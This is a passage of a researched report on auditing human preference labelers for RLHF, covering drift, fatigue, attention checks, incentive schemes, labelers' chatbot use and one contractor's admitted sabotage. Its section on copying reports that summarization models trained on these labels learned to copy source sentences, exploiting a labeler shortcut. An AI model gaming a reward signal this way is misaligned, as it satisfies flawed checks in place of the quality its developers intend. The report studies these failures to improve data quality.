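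The second labeler's rate of "annoying" labels jumped between batches, but only two repeats changed to match. Two changes in the same direction are weak evidence of drift, because chance alone would make them agree half the time. It would take six changes, all in one direction, to bring that probability below 5%. The jump itself was also uncertain, since chance would produce a trend that strong over the whole order about 7% of the time.

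The repeats also could not test this jump, which came between batches, because both showings of an item fell within the same batch. The researchers would have needed to show items from the first batch again during the second.

A preference campaign can miss lasting drift if every repeat follows within a day or two, so it is better to use both short and long gaps. Suppose a labeler, Ines, sees some items again within the same week and sees others from week one again in week six. The same-week repeats measure how often she changes her mind even without drift, and the week-six repeats measure that plus any drift. If she reverses 15% of her same-week judgments and 30% of the older ones, her standard has probably moved, provided there are enough repeats. However, she is more likely to remember recent items, which makes the same-week reversal rate too low and exaggerates the difference.

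Changes in the mix of items can also cause drift. The study cites earlier experiments in which people widened a category when examples of it became rare, even when the experimenters warned them or paid them to be consistent. Similarly, labelers could start to treat small flaws as serious when a better model makes fewer serious errors. The researchers protected their main comparison by mixing old and new papers in random order, so that any drift would affect both alike. A developer comparing two versions of a model can likewise mix their responses within each batch, instead of collecting labels for one version in March and the other in May.

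## Do labelers tire or take shortcuts, and do audits notice?

Few published studies follow preference labelers through a long campaign. Most of the evidence on fatigue and shortcuts comes from people who labeled tweets or images, and it is mixed. In the Setswana project, three students agreed less and less over ten weeks, but hundreds of online workers who described images kept about the same accuracy for months.

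### The decline in the Setswana project

The students in the study by Abdulmumin and colleagues judged the sentiment of tweets, not preferences. They practiced on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then labeled seven batches of 500. Their κ fell from 0.92 to 0.60, and more than half of that drop came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64).

Harder tweets could explain this without any fatigue. The team found almost no link between agreement and a tweet's length, and none between agreement and how confidently a program identified the language as Setswana. But both are weak measures of difficulty, because a short tweet in clear Setswana can still be ironic and hard to label. The students' most common disagreement was over whether a tweet was negative or neutral. It was more than three times as common as any other, and the team attributes it to indirect and ironic political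 comment.

The longer runs of identical labels look like better evidence of fatigue, but run length also depends on how common each label is. If labels come in random order, the average run is about

1 / (1 − the sum of the squared shares of each label).

If three equally common labels appeared in random order, the average run would be 1.5, which is about where the students started. The finished dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which would give 1.62. A batch with only 5% positive tweets, and the rest evenly split, would give 1.83. The rise to between 1.7 and 1.9 could come partly from a shortage of positive tweets in the later batches. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because all three students labeled the same tweets and one showed only a weak trend. Shuffling each student's labels within a batch and measuring the runs again would show how much of the increase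 was due to the mix of labels.

Abdulmumin's team considers timing the best predictor of agreement. The students worked separately, so one might label a tweet days or weeks after another.

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

These figures combine all the batches, but the gaps grew as the project went on, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the seventh. Short gaps therefore come mostly from early work, when the students were fresh and had no exams, and long gaps mostly from late work. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would help separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the stage of the project.

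The batch dates give some reason to doubt that the gap itself matters much. The students labeled the fifth batch between 10 and 18 April, so no gap in it can have been much longer than eight days. The seventh batch had far longer gaps, but its κ was only 4 points lower. The big drop came between the fourth and fifth batches, and the university's first quarter ended on 17 April, with tests and deadlines around that time.

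Discussion between the students might explain the 0.98. For a quarter of the dataset, all three labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other. They typically spent between 9 and 20 seconds on a tweet, so they must have been working at the same time and within a few tweets of each other. The paper says that they worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels, but they may have been in the same room and talked about difficult cases. Discussion greatly increased agreement among Stiennon's researchers. If the students talked early on and later worked alone, κ would have fallen even if they were just as careful.

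The team's main recommendation is to have everyone finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label together online. That would probably raise agreement, but if it works by letting people confer, the labels may be no more accurate. The team also recommends reporting κ for each batch and having labelers redo a small fixed set of items before each new batch. The repeat items would have helped most here, because without them or gold items, nobody can tell whether the students became careless, changed their standards or just stopped conferring.

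### Declines that attention checks missed

The evidence that audits can miss a decline comes from CIFAR-10H, a dataset of image labels. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019) paid 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk to each sort 200 small, blurry pictures into ten categories, such as cat, ship or truck. After every 20 pictures, an obvious one appeared as an attention check. The team removed the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks.

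*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* reanalyzed the answers in the order people gave them. Eighteen people's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from their first 100 pictures to their second 100, and nine of them had passed the attention checks. Other people remained accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures don't explain the declines.

Nine people out of 2,571 is about one in 290, and some of them may just have been unlucky. Average accuracy was 94.9%. If everyone had exactly that accuracy throughout, the difference between a person's first-half and second-half scores would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. About one person in 2,000, or roughly one in the whole dataset, would then fall by more than 10 points by chance.

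But workers differ in accuracy, and the less accurate ones have more variable scores. A worker with a steady accuracy of 85% has about a 2% chance of such a fall. Suppose 5% of the workers were 85% accurate, 10% were 90% accurate and the rest were 96% accurate, which is consistent with the average. Chance would then produce about four falls of this size. So perhaps half of the nine workers really declined, and possibly nearly all of them did. Counting the workers who improved by more than 10 points would give a better estimate, because chance produces rises as often as falls.

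At least one case is too extreme to be luck. One person's accuracy fell to about 15% for around 20 pictures, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and then recovered. They still passed nine of the ten checks. There was one check after every 20 pictures, so a lapse that short would include only about one.

Ten checks would also miss many longer declines. Suppose someone answers perfectly on the checks in the first half of the session, then clicks at random on 30% of everything in the second half. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by about 25 points. But they see only five checks in that half and can miss two, so they still have an 87% chance of passing.

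CIFAR-10H therefore shows that labelers can pass attention checks even when their work seriously declines, but such declines were rare. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so the data are weak evidence of how common declines are after weeks of work.

### Months of steady accuracy

The best evidence that people can keep up their standards comes from Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*. They studied Mechanical Turk workers who described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. The data covered nine months for the descriptions and three months for the other two tasks. The researchers looked at everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks, each of which contained several items:

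| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy barely changed, and workers on the checking task cut their time per item by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. The Setswana students also sped up early on without a drop in agreement, so a labeler who gets faster may just have had more practice.

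Hata's team counted an answer as correct if most other workers accepted it. The researchers' own judgments matched the majority on 98.2% of 1,000 items, and six months later new workers reached the same verdict on 99.3% of 15,000 items. But these items were questions of fact, and agreement this high would be impossible on ordinary preference comparisons, where careful people often differ.

There are also reasons to expect less stability from preference labelers. The median worker in the table spent only about 23 hours describing images, or 6 hours checking answers, spread over a long period. These workers chose their own hours and could stop whenever they were tired or bored, while a contractor with a weekly quota is less free to rest or leave. The table also leaves out people who quit before completing 100 tasks, so it may show mainly that workers who stay are steady.

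Hata and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,134 people to find out why workers were consistent. Participants judged whether descriptions matched images. The pass mark was 70% for some and 96% for others, and only half could see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, although workers with the low pass mark should have been less accurate if they did just enough to get paid. The high pass mark mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 people who had the 96% mark and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. These scores came from very easy attention checks, so subtler shortcuts would not have shown up.

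Some long-term workers did take a subtler shortcut and began writing nearly the same general phrases about every image. The phrases were true, so accuracy stayed high. The researchers found these workers only by measuring how often the same pairs of words came up. By a rough cutoff, about 7% of the people who described images and 2% of those who wrote questions did this.

Hata's team concludes that a developer can identify good workers early and then use fewer gold items. A worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 points on average, compared with 6.9 points when the prediction was the average of all workers. This is good advice if lower effort leads to wrong answers, but the workers who repeated themselves would have passed every gold item, early or late. A preference labeler using a quick rule that usually gives the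 right answer could also pass.

### Fatigue in preference comparisons

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports a direct measure of fatigue among 15 professional preference labelers, split into three groups of five that recorded preferences differently. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour in the group that chose A or B, by 0.06 in the group that used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 in the group that used the paper's own method. These numbers are hard to interpret. If 0.08 means 8 percentage points of agreement, a labeler who started at 75% would fall to chance in about three hours, which seems too fast to be typical. With only five people in each group, one or two tired labelers could also account for the differences.

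Preference labelers can be inconsistent without being tired. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their answers to repeated comparisons, although the original task took only about half an hour. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person had given an identical reply very different ratings. They attributed 25 to the lack of a real preference and only four to confusion or careless reading. These attributions were the researchers' own judgments, and the task was to rate single replies rather than compare two. Still, the findings suggest that much of the inconsistency an audit finds in a late batch may have been there from the start.

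### What reading time can show

A long reading time doesn't necessarily mean that a labeler was careful. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference comparisons so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three hundred people judged ten comparisons each. Labelers agreed less when reading times were longer, probably because people took longer over close calls. They agreed more when they went back to reread a response, which happened in about half of all comparisons.

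A rule that flags fast choices would therefore mostly catch people who had easy comparisons. Comparing a labeler's time with other people's times on the same comparison is fairer. Even then, someone may have a good reason to skip most of a response. As de Langis and colleagues point out, labelers may read only a few words because they are careless or because one response is clearly worse.

People also tended to skip the later parts of responses, even in a session of only ten comparisons, so long-term fatigue can't be the cause. The blurred text made reading harder than usual, which may have encouraged skipping. But if labelers do the same in ordinary work, many will miss mistakes in the last paragraph of a response from their first day on the job, and a chart of their performance over time won't show any decline.

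*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used timing to look for fatigue. Its labelers rated 60 pairs of stories, about 1,000 words per pair, on six qualities. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept the data of one very fast labeler, partly because this person's pace stayed steady, with no sign of rushing. A steady pace is evidence against a decline, but someone who skims every story from the start would also show one. Reading a pair in 108 seconds requires over 550 words a minute, about twice a normal reading speed, and leaves no time for the ratings.

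### Runs and length as signs of a shortcut

Run lengths are easier to interpret in preference work than in the Setswana project if the developer randomizes which response appears on the left. A careful labeler should then choose left and right at random and about equally often, so the average run of same-side choices is 2. The alert Abdulmumin's team suggests, for average runs above 1.8, would therefore go off for nearly everyone in preference work.

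Long runs are also more common than people expect. In Ines's 400 weekly comparisons, chance alone would produce about a dozen runs of five or more choices on the same side, and the longest would typically be eight or nine. A run of 20 would be a good reason to check her work. But checking for long runs will only catch labelers who favor one side, and someone who always picks the longer response will have normal runs.

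To detect that habit, a developer needs to change the length of responses without changing their quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people judge the quality of model outputs, included 300 comparisons in which researchers rewrote the weaker output to reverse which of the two was longer, then asked returning labelers to judge the pair. Suppose labelers choose the better response 80% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter. If length helps and hurts equally, they would choose the better response about 75% of the time if length had no effect, so length shifts their choices by about 5 points either way. Repeating the test every few weeks would show whether labelers relied more on length as the campaign went on.

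### The copying shortcut

Ziegler and colleagues' labelers may all have taken a shortcut when choosing between summaries. The models trained on 60,000 of these choices learned to copy whole sentences from the original text, and did so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

Labelers preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They liked an even simpler method, copying only the first three sentences of the text, slightly more.

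Labelers who read everything carefully could still have preferred the copied summaries, because the instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copied summaries for Reddit posts and 29 of those for news articles were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries.

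Ziegler and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation, because it doesn't account for why labelers strongly preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones. They suspect that some labelers mainly checked whether the sentences appeared in the original, which is much faster than judging whether a summary covers the important points. Nobody observed the labelers at work, so this is a guess. Some of the human-written summaries may also have included details that weren't in the text, and the instructions told labelers to mark such summaries down.

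Whatever the cause, the labelers were rewarding something the researchers didn't want, and the quality checks missed it. The researchers blame this partly on collecting labels during training, which made checking harder. But the way Scale made its gold items would have been a problem even with more time.

### Why consensus can't reveal a shared shortcut

Scale's gold answers came mostly from comparisons on which several trusted labelers agreed. Requiring agreement screens out random errors, because several people are unlikely to make the same one, but labelers who share a shortcut can agree on a wrong answer.

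Suppose a Reddit user asks whether to leave a job. One summary of the post copies three of its sentences about the office. The other says in new words that the user wants to quit but fears losing their health insurance. The second is better, but labelers who favor copied text choose the first 80% of the time.

If three such labelers judge the pair, they all choose the copied summary 51% of the time and all choose the better one 0.8% of the time. So when they agree, the gold answer is wrong in about 98% of cases. Requiring five labelers to agree raises this to 99.9%. A stricter agreement rule removes random errors, but it makes the gold answer more likely to be wrong when most labelers tend to make the same mistake.

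The audit then penalizes careful labelers instead of those taking shortcuts. If a fifth of the gold items are like this one, and the copied summary really is better in the rest, a labeler who always picks the copied text will score nearly 100%. A labeler who reads carefully and always picks the better summary will score about 80%, low enough for the CUSUM chart described earlier to flag them.

Agreement tracking and repeat items can both miss a shared shortcut, because labelers who use it agree with one another and with their own earlier choices. A shared shortcut is one possible reason Ziegler's labelers seemed to agree more with each other than with the researchers on the Reddit summaries.

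Finding a shared shortcut therefore takes evidence from outside the group. Ziegler's team discovered the copying by measuring how much of the trained model's text came from the original, but by then they had already trained the model on the labels. A developer could check earlier by comparing how often labelers and researchers choose the summary with more copied text when judging the same pairs. If labelers choose it 80% of the time and researchers 50%, the labelers are probably giving copying too much weight. Researchers may share the shortcut too, especially if they are in a hurry, but gold items with planted errors avoid this problem.

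## How do labelers respond to being audited?

The calculations so far treat a labeler's attentiveness rate, η, as a fixed trait that an audit measures. But labelers know that someone checks their work, and they can choose how carefully to do it. *How Humans Help LLMs* and the gold-item study by Liu and colleagues both analyze this choice with a principal-agent model. Economists use these models when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work that the principal can't fully observe.

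In the model, the labeler chooses η. Careful work takes effort, and each further increase in η takes at least as much effort as the one before. The labeler weighs this effort against the pay and turns the job down if an alternative would leave them better off. The developer weighs the value of better labels against what it pays for them.

In the ideal case, the developer could see η directly and agree on a fixed fee for the level of care that is worth its cost. That level is below 1, because preventing the last few lapses costs more than it is worth. It is about 0.94 with the formulas that *How Humans Help LLMs* uses in its simulations. A real developer sees only the results of n checked items and has to base the pay on those. The "gap" in both papers is how much worse off this leaves the developer than in the ideal case.

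### A pass mark and a bonus

A simple scheme pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the labeler gets enough checked items right. Suppose Ines earns a bonus worth 100 points to her if she gets at least 80% of her gold items right. Judging a share η of her comparisons carefully takes effort equivalent to losing 40η² points. If careful people choose the fixed answer 95% of the time, her expected score is 80% when η is 0.67. The table shows the best η for her in this invented case.

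| Gold items checked | Her best η | Expected gold score | Chance of missing the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.88 | 90% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 87% | 1.9% |
| 400 | 0.76 | 84% | 0.9% |

With more gold items, Ines's score depends less on luck, so she needs a smaller safety margin above the pass mark and can put in less effort. Extra care raises her pay only if it turns a fail into a pass, which rarely happens once she is well above the mark.

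The developer can respond by raising the pass mark as the number of checks grows. But Ines will still choose an η only a little above the mark, so she will sometimes fail through bad luck. The developer has to compensate labelers who dislike uncertain pay for this risk. If Ines kept her η at 0.88, her chance of missing the bonus on 400 items would be less than one in a million. Because she adjusts it, the chance is almost one in a hundred. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that, for this reason, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

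### Pay that rises with the score

The alternative is linear pay, which rises in proportion to the share of checked items the labeler gets right. No passing score lets labelers ease off once they are above it, so extra care earns the same reward whether their score is 70% or 90%. Luck changes the pay a little instead of deciding the whole bonus. The variance of an average score over n checked items is proportional to 1/n, and the gap shrinks at the same rate.

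Both formulas describe only how fast the gap closes. Each has an unknown constant factor, so the percentages are relative to the same scheme at 25 checks and cannot be used to compare the two schemes.

| Checked items (n) | 1/√(n log n) | Gap left with a pass mark | 1/n | Gap left with linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.111 | 100% | 0.040 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.047 | 42% | 0.010 | 25% |
| 400 | 0.020 | 18% | 0.0025 | 6% |

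The paper also proves that no payment scheme can shrink the gap faster than 1/n, although another scheme might leave a smaller gap at a given n. In practice, the time needed to answer enough gold items limits both schemes. At 20 gold items a week, Ines would take five weeks to answer 100 and 20 weeks to answer 400, and a bonus based on all 400 would reward work she did months earlier.

Making checks clearer helps as much as adding more of them. For a labeler with η = 0.8, one clear gold item (c̄ = 0.9) is as informative as five or six ordinary comparisons that an expert re-judges (c̄ = 0.5).

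### Does the model describe real labelers?

To set linear pay correctly, the developer has to know how burdensome the labeler finds careful work. Suppose it sets the pay to get an η of 0.82 from Ines, but she finds careful work a quarter more burdensome than it assumed. Ignoring risk, her η will be about 0.66. With the 80% pass mark and 100 gold items, the same mistake would lower it only from 0.82 to 0.81. This is a strong practical argument for a pass mark, despite its slower rate. Liu and colleagues similarly say that linear contracts give the company less clear control over what labelers do.

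The results also depend on labelers disliking risk. If Ines cared only about her average pay, linear pay could reach the ideal with a single checked item, as long as enough money depended on it. Few people who needed the income would accept that arrangement. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report on US data workers, lists low wages and loss of access to work among the workers' problems, so it is plausible that many of them dislike risk.

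The same report lists unclear evaluation metrics. Labelers can't do just enough to pass unless they know roughly where the pass mark is, and several of the developers described earlier have never published theirs. Not knowing the mark might make labelers more careful, or it might convince them that care isn't rewarded. The model doesn't account for either reaction.

It also assumes that labelers can choose any η between 0 and 1. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii on agents who can choose from only a few levels of effort. In that case a pass mark works much better, and the gap shrinks exponentially with the number of checks, because the test only has to distinguish between widely separated levels. A labeler's decision whether to read the responses at all may be closer to this case than to a fine adjustment of η.

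Pay isn't workers' only motive. The model predicts that they will ease off when the pass mark is low, but workers in the experiment by Hata and colleagues did not, perhaps because the task was easy and being careful took little effort. However, Liu and colleagues cite research by Harris (2011) in which rewards tied to gold questions made workers more accurate.

Liu and colleagues also mention payment schemes that encourage workers to skip questions they are unsure about. These schemes could suit factual tasks, but in preference data they would remove many close calls, and a reward model needs those to learn that people are divided.

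Either scheme rewards careful work only if labelers treat gold items like any others, so gold items stop being useful once labelers can recognize them.

### When a chatbot makes the choice

A labeler who asks a chatbot can score well on gold items with much less effort. For 404 Media, Cox interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. One called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another shared what they said was a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor admitted using AI because "I just needed a little boost", and felt no joy in the work or sense of contributing to society.

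Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models to complete projects. Reviewers have to rely on overall patterns instead of detection software, and they are not allowed to use Grammarly or machine translation either. This shows that employers take the problem seriously, but the contractors spoke anonymously, and nobody said how many people were dismissed or how many dismissals were mistaken.

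Gold items are a poor defense against labelers who use chatbots, because the items need near-certain answers, which a chatbot is most likely to get right. A developer who selects gold items with a reward model, as Liu and colleagues propose, is choosing questions that a machine can already answer. Harder items with planted errors may not help much, since a chatbot can also check a date or a sum.

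On gold items, a labeler who asks a chatbot for answers would look like someone with an η close to 1. If the chatbot gets 99% of them right and a careful person gets 95%, the labeler who asks the chatbot more will even earn more under linear pay. But the labels on all the other comparisons will lack the labeler's own judgment.

Suppose 73% of people prefer the short answer to the necklace prompt, but a chatbot always picks the long one. If the chatbot makes a fifth of the choices, the recorded share for the short answer falls to 58%, and the reward gap that fits the data shrinks from 1 to 0.34. Coin flips on a fifth of the choices would shrink the gap only to about 0.78, because random errors partly cancel out, whereas people who consult the same chatbot all push the data in the same direction.

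The developer may not notice the damage. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which people who saw a model's suggestions became more confident in their labels. Models scored much higher when tested against these labels than against labels from unaided people. An answer key that labelers produce with AI help could therefore make both the labelers and the reward model look better than they are.

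*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses the approach mentioned earlier, looking for agreement between workers beyond what a language model's answers explain. Suppose a chatbot prefers the longer response in 100 comparisons. Two people who read the responses may both reject the longer one in many of the same comparisons, because they notice the same flaws. Two people who copied the chatbot would do so only by accident. This method needs no gold items and looks for human judgment directly. However, the developer has to collect a model's answers for comparison, and a labeler may have used a different model. The paper tested combinations of five models, all now old. Two careful labelers with very different tastes might also share few objections to the chatbot's choices.

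### How common is AI use?

The recent measurements come from written survey answers, not preference labels. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They checked records of how people entered their text and, in most groups, people's own admissions for signs that a person had used AI to help write at least one answer.

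| Group | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10-minute survey | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, asked not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, copying and pasting blocked | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The difference between the two platforms is far too large to be due to chance. It is much less certain that asking people not to use AI worked, because the evidence is four suspected users in one group and none in the other. If the request had no effect, chance would produce a split that uneven about 12% of the time. Xu and Malkin also had no way to confirm who had used AI.

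Blocking copying and pasting seems to have reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk, but it didn't ensure that people made an effort. Among the workers who were blocked, 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question or an unrelated reply.

The suspected AI users were also less likely to correctly answer a multiple-choice question that tested whether they had understood the survey (67.4%, compared with 90.9% of the others), although three current chatbots all got it right. Xu and Malkin think that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. If so, preference labelers may have less reason to use a chatbot than people who write, since clicking A or B at random is even easier than asking one. Gold items would catch that carelessness. Labelers are probably more tempted to use a chatbot when the responses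 are long or technical, or when they have to explain their choices.

Researchers' experience suggests crowdworkers' use of AI is widespread. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had received some they believed were AI-generated. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting AI use. These figures count researchers who noticed any AI use, so they don't show how many workers used it.

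Almost two-thirds of the 44 had treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users are fast.

Earlier estimates also varied by platform and task. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used AI to summarize text, which chatbots do well. *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research* surveyed workers on three platforms at two points in time. Reported AI use was much higher on Mechanical Turk than on the other two platforms and did not change over time. In a 2025 survey led by a different Zhang and cited by Velutharambath and colleagues, 34% of Prolific participants said they used AI for open-ended questions.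 None of the Prolific participants in the drone survey admitted using it, so self-reports are unreliable.

These figures suggest that the choice of platform or vendor matters a great deal, but they can't be carried over to a preference campaign, where the developer may know its labelers, train them and employ them for months. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns that AI use may be especially harmful when the goal is to capture the diversity of people's preferences, as it is for some preference datasets.

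### Deliberately bad labels

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. They wanted to sabotage the models' training and had felt guilty about doing this kind of work. This single anonymous account shows that sabotage happens, but not how often. Sabotage also falls outside the principal-agent model, in which labelers may be lazy but never want the data to be bad.

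Clear gold items easily catch a labeler who consistently picks the worst response. Such a labeler would get about 5% of these items right, and the running score described earlier would usually flag them after three gold items. If 5% of comparisons are gold, that takes about 60 comparisons, or less than a day of work at Ines's pace. Repeat items would not catch this labeler, because their choices are consistent.

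Reversing an honest choice distorts the data twice as much as choosing at random. The contractor doubted that reversing choices made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. That is a fair point when several people judge each comparison and the developer combines their answers. But if each comparison gets only one label, nobody can outvote the person reversing choices, and every reversed choice stays in the training data unless the developer removes it.

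## What should happen to a flagged labeler and their past work?

Even a good audit can easily flag the wrong person. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 labelers and 50 of them (5%) are careless. The audit catches 90% of the careless labelers and falsely flags 5% of the careful ones. It will flag 45 careless labelers and about 48 careful ones, so only 49% of the flagged labelers are careless. The false-alarm rate is low, but it applies to a group 19 times as large. If only 1% of all labelers were careless, 15% of the flagged labelers would be careless.

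A second check on new items, with the same error rates, helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of those in the first:

| Checks failed | Careless labelers (of 50) | Careful labelers (of 950) | Share who are careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 41 | 2 | 94% |
| Two, if half of the false alarms recur | 41 | 24 | 63% |

A second check on a flagged labeler can repeat a false alarm if it shares a flaw with the first, such as an answer key that favors long responses. It is therefore more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as repeat items or a review by someone who doesn't know about the flag.

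Until the second result arrives, about half of the flagged labelers are probably careful, and suspending everyone flagged would unfairly deny them pay.

### Four responses

A developer can combine these responses, and the right mix depends on what went wrong:

| Response | What it does to the data | What it does to the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and retraining | May improve future labels, leaves past errors in place | Keeps the job, but may have to train without pay |
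| Lower weight | Weakens good and bad labels alike, past and future | Keeps the job and may never find out |
| Removal | Stops new errors, leaves past ones in place | Loses the income |
| Relabeling earlier work | Replaces past errors, at the price of a second label | No direct effect, unless the company takes back pay |

Feedback suits a labeler who has misunderstood the instructions or whose standards have drifted. If a labeler is sabotaging the data, it makes more sense to remove them and discard their labels.

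### Does feedback restore quality?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether feedback restores the quality of preference labelers' work after it has declined. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012) asked Mechanical Turk workers to review six products they owned. One group got no feedback, another judged its own reviews against a checklist, and a third got comments from an expert after each review. A researcher rated each review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group it came from.

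| Group | People analyzed | Average rating | Change per review | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 49 | 5.69 | −0.03 | 47% |
| Self-assessment | 20 | 6.35 | +0.25 | 78% |
| Expert feedback | 36 | 6.01 | +0.10 | 61% |

Workers who received either kind of feedback did better work, but more of them also left. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that weak workers may have quit when they realized someone would assess them. By a rough calculation, removing the lowest-rated third of reviews from the group without feedback would have raised its average by as much as self-assessment appeared to. Workers' improvement from one review to the next is better evidence of learning, but it was clear only in the self-assessment group of 20 people.

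A developer could ask a flagged labeler to use a checklist after each comparison to assess whether they read both responses to the end and checked the facts. This self-assessment takes no expert time, but it can't replace an audit. The workers in the experiment rated their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did.

### Learning the answer key

Higher scores after retraining may only mean that the labeler has learned what the developer wants to see. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows how readily people adopt a rule for expressing preferences. Participants compared short routes driven by a vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. The researchers taught some participants to prefer the route with more points and others the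 route with better decisions. These rules can conflict because a badly driven route may happen to pass more coins.

People followed whichever rule they had learned, although the game's rewards were the same for everyone. In a follow-up experiment, they had to apply the rule in a new setting, where training in one of the rules had no effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the task was too tiring. Routes in a game are quite unlike chatbot answers, but the result is a reason to test retrained labelers on kinds of prompts that the training didn't cover.

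Whether imitation is a problem depends on what the labels are for. Coyne quotes the InstructGPT team as aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". A labeler who learns to choose as the researchers would serves that purpose. If the developer wants the labeler's own opinion, teaching the labeler to imitate the researchers destroys the information the developer is paying for. In that case, feedback can safely address missed facts and unread paragraphs, but not the labeler's taste.

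Feedback also uses up gold items, because a labeler who sees the fixed answer knows that the comparison was a test, so the developer needs fresh items to check whether the retraining worked.

### Weighting labelers instead of removing them

A developer who is unsure about a labeler can give that person's choices less influence. The classic method comes from Dawid and Skene, who showed in 1979 how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the correct answers. It works in a loop:

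1. Start with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each labeler gives each possible answer when a particular answer is correct.
3. Recalculate the probability of each correct answer, giving more influence to labelers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose the current estimates are that Ines is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time. Ines chooses response A and both colleagues choose B. If A is better, the probability of these three choices is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. With no other information, the probability that A is better is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, even though B won the vote.

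This works well when correct answers exist. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated labelers sorting products into categories, with three, five or seven votes per product. Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when no simulated labelers were adversarial. Weighting each labeler by a single reliability score barely beat the majority vote.

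*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It allowed three answers (A, B or a tie) and gave comparisons more weight in training when reliable labelers agreed. On MultiPref, this raised one chatbot's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%, while dropping the comparisons on which labelers felt least confident raised it to 45.2%. With a stronger starting model, the weighting lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%.

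Huang and colleagues' reliability scores would be a bad basis for removing labelers. The lowest scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to labelers who had judged very few comparisons, so a cutoff would have removed mainly newcomers. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labelers, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list in place of the labeler's identity, but different people may have filled the same position.

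### Why one true answer is a poor assumption

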